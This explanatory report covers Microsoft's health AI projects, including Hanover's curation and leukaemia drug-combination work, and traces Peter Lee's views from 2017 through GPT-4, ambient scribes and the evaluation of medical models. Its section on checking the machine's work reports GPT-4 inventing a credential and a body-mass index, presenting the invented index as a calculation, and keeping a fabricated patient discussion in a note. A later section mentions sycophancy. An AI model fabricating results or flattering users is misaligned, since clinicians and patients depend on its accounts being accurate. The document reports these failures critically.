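In *Breaching the curation bottleneck with human-machine reading symbiosis*, Wong, Rao and colleagues (2021) compared curation by hand with software-assisted curation in a series of events they called "curathons". The software could double the curators' speed. For drugs with few entries in the database, it increased the number of findings about tenfold.

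Doubling the speed is a much smaller gain than cutting eight hours to seconds, but it is more realistic because people still had to read and judge what the software found. The tenfold increase applies only to drugs that already had little in the database, where a few new findings make a large difference. The study came from the two organisations that built and used the tool, so both had an interest in its success.

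It also changed the developers' goal. Researchers had generally assumed that an assistant should avoid false alarms, but Wong and colleagues found it more important that the software miss as little as possible. A curator can quickly reject a false alarm but may never come across a paper that the software left out.

### Drug combinations for leukaemia

Hanover's more ambitious goal was to predict which drugs would work together. Tumours often become resistant to a single targeted drug. Poon showed Bass photographs of a melanoma patient whose tumours disappeared and then returned within weeks. Adding a second drug might prevent resistance, but the hundreds of targeted drugs available can be combined into tens of thousands of pairs.

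Microsoft worked on Project Hanover with the Knight Cancer Institute at Oregon Health and Science University (OHSU). They chose to focus on acute myeloid leukaemia, an often fatal blood cancer whose treatment had improved little in decades. The institute's director, Brian Druker, was known for pioneering Gleevec, a drug that transformed the treatment of another form of leukaemia.

Their main joint publication, *Molecularly targeted drug combinations demonstrate selective effectiveness* (Kurtz, Eide and colleagues, 2017), tested 48 drug pairs on cells from 122 patients with blood cancers. Nearly all the pairs that included a BCL2 inhibitor, which blocks a protein that helps cancer cells survive, showed an added benefit in myeloid cancers.

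Poon and two Microsoft colleagues, Ravi Pandya and William Bolosky, co-wrote the paper, but machine reading probably contributed little. The team paired drugs of different classes that act on separate biological pathways, and the paper's abstract does not mention predictions drawn from the literature. The drug testing also began before Microsoft announced Hanover. Kurtz, Traer and colleagues (2015), including Pandya and Bolosky, had presented *Identification of Effective Targeted Drug Combinations Using Functional Ex Vivo Screening* at a conference the previous December.

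One drug combination from this work still looks promising. OHSU offered to license its finding that some patients might benefit from taking venetoclax, a BCL2 inhibitor, with the breast cancer drug palbociclib. A later study of more than 300 leukaemia samples found this pair the most effective of 25 combinations, according to Scientific Frontline's *Researchers find breast cancer drug boosts leukemia treatment* (2025). The researchers confirmed the effect in mice carrying human leukaemia cells, but that does not show that it helps patients.

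The Oregon researchers have also tested a different combination, venetoclax with ruxolitinib, in people whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. The Mark Foundation's *Drug Combinations to Preempt Resistance in AML* lists this phase 1 trial, published in 2026. None of the three Microsoft researchers is an author, and nothing in the listing connects the choice of drugs to Hanover.

### The promise to "solve" cancer

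Microsoft announced Hanover as part of a much larger promise that computer scientists could help "solve" cancer. The word appeared in the headline of Microsoft's article on its cancer research, written by Linn. It came from Jasmin Fisher, a biologist at the company's Cambridge laboratory, who believed that cancer could be solved in her lifetime. She would consider it solved once doctors knew how to control it, even if the disease didn't disappear.

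Fisher worked on a separate project, a program for modelling how cells communicate, and thought of cancer as a faulty program that scientists could debug. Her colleague Andrew Phillips pointed out the main weakness of this comparison, telling Linn that people built computers and know how they work, but much of what happens inside a cell is still a mystery. He said the group's goal of programming cells to fight disease was far off. Poon was also cautious about Hanover, saying "there is so much work to be done".

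Anil Goud, a medical director at Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, described practical obstacles to Bass. Findings from the software had to reach doctors during their normal work, insurers had to agree to pay for unfamiliar drug combinations, and researchers had to find enough suitable patients to test them. Goud still thought cancer medicine could hardly manage its growing volume of data without machine learning.

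Hanover's results support Goud's view better than Fisher's. The software helped curators find published evidence sooner, which is useful to an oncologist looking for a treatment. But it could only find what researchers had already published, and the Oregon team still had to test its drug combinations on patients' cells.

### From papers to patients' records

Poon's group has since moved from research papers to images and patient records. GigaPath, published in 2024 with the Providence health system and the University of Washington, is a general-purpose model for analysing microscope slides of tumours. BiomedParse, also published in 2024, identifies and outlines structures in nine types of medical image, a broader version of what InnerEye did on CT scans. TRIALSCOPE, published in 2025, uses records from ordinary patient care to simulate clinical trials. GigaTIME generates virtual patient populations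 for studying the cells in and around tumours, according to Microsoft Research's *News & features*.

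## From Healthcare NExT to GPT-4: what Lee said and when

Most of the warnings in Lee's later writing about GPT-4 date from 2017. In November of that year, nine months after Healthcare NExT launched, he told Xconomy that AI would assist radiologists and not replace them, that machine learning could mistake a correlation for a cause, that training data could be biased, and that every technology was "double-edged". He returned to all four points after he began testing GPT-4 in 2022, but his estimate of how much a single model could do had changed.

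### The warnings of 2017

Lee described radiotherapy planning as hours of tapping on pixels with a little artistry. He wanted InnerEye to take over the tapping and leave the artistry to the doctor. He called the idea that AI would replace radiologists a popular misconception, but said only that he didn't think it was coming and that it was "certainly not true today".

Lee's point about causes came from medical research. He thought very large datasets made it tempting to draw firm causal conclusions from the patterns in them. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so a later difference in health between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Machine learning mostly finds patterns in records of care that wasn't randomised. A model might find, for example, that patients on a certain drug die more often, but this could be because doctors give the drug to the sickest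 patients.

He was less specific about bias, urging "caution and humility" because examples of it were appearing in other uses of AI. In his remark about double-edged technology, he said he had believed early in his career that more technology was always better, but now thought this had never been true.

By early 2019 Lee had a more technical worry. He told TWIML that a surprisingly small number of bad training examples could make an image-reading network fail, and that researchers did not yet fully understand these failures. He compared medical imaging to driverless cars, where safety comes first.

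### The GPT-4 assignment

At the end of summer 2022, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Lee about a secret model codenamed Davinci3. Lee recalled in a 2023 talk published by Harvard's Countway Library that they wanted to know what it would mean for health care. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4 in March 2023. *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, 2023) describes the work as an assignment from both companies and says that Lee had used the model daily for more than six months before its release.

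In Microsoft Research's *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a podcast series that began in March 2025, Lee said OpenAI's claims had at first seemed impossible. He was annoyed with colleagues who were impressed, because he thought they had been duped, and he was concerned that Microsoft was about to make a big bet on the technology. Using the model himself changed his mind. Lee told this story after he had become an advocate, so it is less reliable than a statement made at the time, but one of his co-authors remembers that autumn in much the same way.

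That co-author was Isaac Kohane, a paediatric endocrinologist who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. Lee called him because he felt he didn't know enough about medicine. Kohane found it hard to reconcile Lee's sober reputation with what he was describing, which sounded like science fiction. Carey Goldberg, a medical journalist, joined them to make the book readable. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the project urgent. Within days, a colleague who ran a clinic told Lee that its receptionist was already using ChatGPT to write notes to patients after their visits.

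The book argued that GPT-4 could transform medicine, that its risks called for the widest possible testing, and that work on broad access should begin at once. Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) made a shorter version of the case in *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine on 30 March 2023.

### Paperwork, from EmpowerMD to ambient scribes

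Clinical notes are the clearest link between the two periods. Lee told Microsoft Research in 2020 that some doctors who worked with Microsoft called their evening documentation "pajama time" because they finished it in bed. He said a US primary care doctor spent almost twice as long on documentation as on patients.

EmpowerMD, the research project with UPMC, was an early attempt at an ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. In the design Microsoft described in February 2018, speech recognition would turn the conversation into text, and a second service would interpret the language. Microsoft adapted both to medicine and added a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical concepts. The system would also learn from what doctors said and did. Microsoft gave no figures for the system's accuracy or the time it saved.

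In the experiments, doctors did not trust everything in a drafted note because they couldn't see why the software had written it. Lee told TWIML that the team therefore let them click on an entry to go to the matching place in the transcript.

Microsoft then moved from research to a product, partnering with Nuance in October 2019 to develop ambient scribes. Many doctors already used Nuance's speech recognition software for dictation. Microsoft agreed to buy the company in April 2021 for $19.7 billion, including debt, and completed the purchase in March 2022, a few months before Lee learned about GPT-4.

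In a 2025 discussion with his co-authors for Microsoft Research, Lee said he had disagreed with colleagues over whether Microsoft should make a scribe. He would have preferred fifty other companies to build them on Microsoft's cloud, and he hadn't expected hospitals to pay for a product that brought in no extra revenue. He admitted he had so far been wrong about the hospitals.

GPT-4 made drafting a note much simpler. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues gave it the transcript of a visit and asked in one sentence for a summary in the form of a doctor's note. They had also experimented with conversations recorded by Nuance's scribe, DAX, but used a public dataset for the published example to protect patients' privacy. Petro, the third author, worked for Nuance.

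Randomised trials published in 2025 suggest that scribes save little writing time, at least at first. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians at UCLA Health to spend two months using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, using a rival product called Nabla, or working as usual. Nabla cut note-writing time by 9.5 per cent compared with working as usual. DAX cut it by 1.7 per cent, which could have been chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger.

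Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, looked mainly at burnout. They gave 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin an AI scribe made by Abridge, at randomly staggered starting dates over 24 weeks. The clinicians' burnout scores fell once they had the scribe. They rated their own burnout and knew when they had the scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect their expectations.

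Kohane had already told Microsoft Research that doctors were adopting scribes faster than any technology he had seen, and that they did so because they liked being able to look at their patients, not to save time. This was close to the benefit Lee had promised in 2019, when he complained that his own doctor typed throughout his examinations. Kohane also suspected that doctors in trials checked their notes with unusual care because they knew researchers were watching. If so, the trials could understate the time scribes save, and doctors would check their notes less carefully in ordinary use.

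Scribes can also affect what patients and insurers pay. After a dermatologist removed a growth from Lee's cheek, Lee found that a human scribe had written that the growth stopped him from wearing a COVID mask safely. Nobody had mentioned this during the visit, but it justified full reimbursement. Lee suspected that an AI scribe would not have added it. Kohane replied that hospitals short of money would adjust the software until it did. *President of Microsoft Science saw ChatGPT coming* (March 2026), an interview with Lee on Lifers with Christina Farr, included this kind of inflated billing among the risks of ambient scribes.

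### Checking the machine's work

Lee's advice on human review became more detailed after GPT-4. In 2023 he told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, that a person must verify any diagnosis GPT-4 suggested. He also proposed that the doctor reach a diagnosis first and then ask GPT-4 to criticise it. That December he told a room of health professionals to do their own work and then use AI as a "second set of eyes", according to Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023).

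The order matters because of anchoring bias, which researchers later measured in the OSAIRIS study. A doctor who has already reached a diagnosis can't anchor on the machine's. The advice doesn't apply to scribes, because their purpose is to write the first draft.

GPT-4 also made a different kind of mistake from the ones Lee had described in 2017. When asked how it knew so much about a diabetes drug, an early version generated the answer that it had a master's degree in public health. These false statements, usually called hallucinations, are hard to catch because they read as fluently as true ones. Lee and colleagues suggested using a second session of GPT-4 to check the first one's output.

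Their own example shows the limits of this method. GPT-4's note on a 20-year-old runner with anorexia gave her body-mass index as 14.8, although the transcript did not include her weight. A check in a second session found that the figure had no source. The clinician then supplied a weight of 87 pounds, and GPT-4 rewrote the note to say that this weight and her height of 5 feet 5 inches gave an index of 14.8. They actually give 14.5, so GPT-4 had kept the invented number and presented it as the result of a calculation.

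The second session also missed a more serious problem. The note said the clinician had discussed possible hospitalisation with the patient and her mother, but no such discussion appears in the transcript, and the sentence was still in the corrected version. A doctor relying on the automatic check in this example would have signed a false record. The article reports that the public release of GPT-4 no longer invented the index.

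Lee became more hopeful about bias. He told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that models share the biases of the people whose writing they learn from, but that GPT-4 was very good at spotting bias in people's decisions. In 2025 he thought the book had underplayed the problem. Kohane disagreed, arguing that developers can measure and partly correct a model's bias, which is practically impossible with 100,000 doctors.

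Lee's view of causation also shifted. In the book, he and his colleagues repeat the old warning about correlations and say it is not settled whether GPT-4 can reason about causes. Speaking at the Countway Library that spring, Lee went further and said it sometimes "clearly displays causal reasoning". Even if he is right, the warning of 2017 still applies. A model may be able to explain how a drug works, but researchers would still need a trial or a careful statistical study to find out whether the drug helped the patients in a hospital's records.

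Lee's views changed most on the role of doctors. In 2017 he expected machines to do the drudgery while doctors kept the skilled work. By 2025 he had told Microsoft Research that machines would increasingly replace doctors' skills as well, and that patients might one day object to a doctor working without a computer. He still thought people would need human doctors, because people who are ill want an authority they trust.

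### One model for many jobs

Microsoft's earlier health projects needed a separate system for each task, but GPT-4 could summarise a paper, draft a note or answer a patient's questions without special training. Lee and colleagues called it the first general-purpose machine intelligence to make a meaningful contribution to health care, and contrasted it with earlier "narrow AI".

This went against the approach of Poon's group, which had trained PubMedBERT only on medical text. But GPT-4 did not replace all of the earlier work. The book's examples were nearly all text, and none showed that GPT-4 could outline a tumour on a scan. Goldberg later said the authors had "totally missed" the arrival of models that could also interpret images.

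GPT-4's breadth also made it harder to test. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues acknowledged that narrow models benefited from "a precisely defined operating envelope", meaning clear limits on what they were for, and asked how anyone should evaluate a tool without one. Their evidence was mostly a handful of conversations. Millenson (2023) complained in a Forbes column that the article called GPT-4's answers to doctors' questions generally useful without giving specifics.

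GPT-4's main result was a score of more than 90 per cent on questions from the US medical licensing exam. That is impressive for a model with no special medical training, but it may have seen some of the questions before. It had learned from public web pages, and Kohane pointed out that outsiders did not know which medical sources they included. Lee was also sceptical of licensing AI systems the way states license doctors. He said exams for people are based on the assumption that the candidate has common sense and cares about life, and nobody can assume that of a machine.

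Later tests have moved towards whole cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers had a system ask questions and order tests step by step on 304 difficult published cases. Its most accurate version diagnosed 85.5 per cent correctly, against 20 per cent for a group of physicians who had to work without reference books or colleagues. But doctors may not benefit from a system that scores well. In the podcast series, Sébastien Bubeck, Lee's co-author on the journal article, described an experiment in which doctors alone were right about 75 per cent of the time, ChatGPT alone 90 per cent, and doctors using ChatGPT only 80 per cent. Lee told Microsoft Research in 2025 that evaluation had not become much deeper since the book.

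### What the authors say they missed

The book opens with Davinci3 scolding Lee for asking it to impersonate Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's elderly mother. It replied that Kohane and his mother deserved better. Kohane found this early version easier to trust because it argued with him. Later models instead agreed with users too readily, a fault known as sycophancy, which Lee said the authors had not foreseen.

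Kohane gave an example of how much a model's answer can depend on the role it is given. He and his colleagues described a short boy with low but measurable growth hormone and asked GPT-4 whether to treat him. It recommended growth hormone when told to act as a paediatric endocrinologist, but recommended against it when told to act as an insurer's adviser. Kohane thought the insurer's answer was medically better, but he worried that whoever wrote a product's hidden instructions could change decisions for thousands of patients.

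In the last episode of the series, Lee told Microsoft Research that the book had concentrated too much on individual doctors, nurses and patients and neglected the teams and health systems they work in. He also thought it had focused too much on diagnosis, a habit he said was common among technologists. The authors had expected AI to be catching more medication errors by then. Goldberg knew of no sign that AI was shortening patients' journeys through the health system.

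### How much Healthcare NExT shaped these views

Lee has said that one lesson of the health work was that doctors needed a way to trace a drafted note back to the conversation. He also called InnerEye a great learning experience, because it took his team through the whole process of building a medical tool, including clinical validation and working with device makers. In 2020 he described his years among health professionals as one of the big periods of growth in his life, though he didn't say how they had changed his thinking about AI.

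Lee has traced some of his other views to sources outside Healthcare NExT. He told TWIML that he learned the importance of explanations from software for Microsoft's sales staff, who would not offer a customer a 20 per cent discount just because an algorithm recommended it. In 2025 he said that predicting AI scribes had not been very risky, because clinics already employed human scribes and companies in India were listening in on visits by phone. He did not mention EmpowerMD. The book's opening chapter traces his caution to Carnegie Mellon and DARPA and does not mention Healthcare NExT.

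The similar wording in 2017 and 2023 therefore proves little, especially since others held the same views. In June 2017, five months before Lee's interview with Xconomy, Kohane published an article about using an algorithm to manage his mother's heart failure. According to the summary that Davinci3 wrote for the book, he argued that AI could improve medical decisions but could not replace trust, empathy and vigilance. Lee's warning about correlation and causation was also already common in statistics.

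Lee also had a family reason to care about medical AI. His father was seriously ill for almost two years and died in 2023. Lee and his two sisters lived hundreds of miles away and quarrelled over how to use a 15-minute call with a specialist, until they gave GPT-4 the test results and medication list and asked it what to discuss. He told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that this made them feel more in control. The experience probably explains why he discusses patients and their relatives so much in his later work, after hardly mentioning them in his 2017 remarks on AI's limits.

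Microsoft's interests are harder to separate from Lee's. The company was OpenAI's partner and had just bought Nuance, and its technology chief had helped give Lee the assignment. Lee and his colleagues admitted their bias as employees of the organisations behind GPT-4. According to the book, neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had editorial control, but Altman wrote the foreword, and Lee worried that readers would take the book for "sales for Microsoft technologies". His claim in both periods that AI assists doctors also suits a company that sells software to hospitals.

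Lee was still sceptical of GPT-4 after more than five years of health work, so the assignment and his own use of the model best explain why he became an advocate. Healthcare NExT probably mattered most for clinical notes, where he had already seen doctors hesitate over a machine's draft. It seems to have affected his view of health systems less. Although he had spent much of the programme trying to move data between hospitals, he said in 2025 that he never stepped back to think about the whole system while writing the book.
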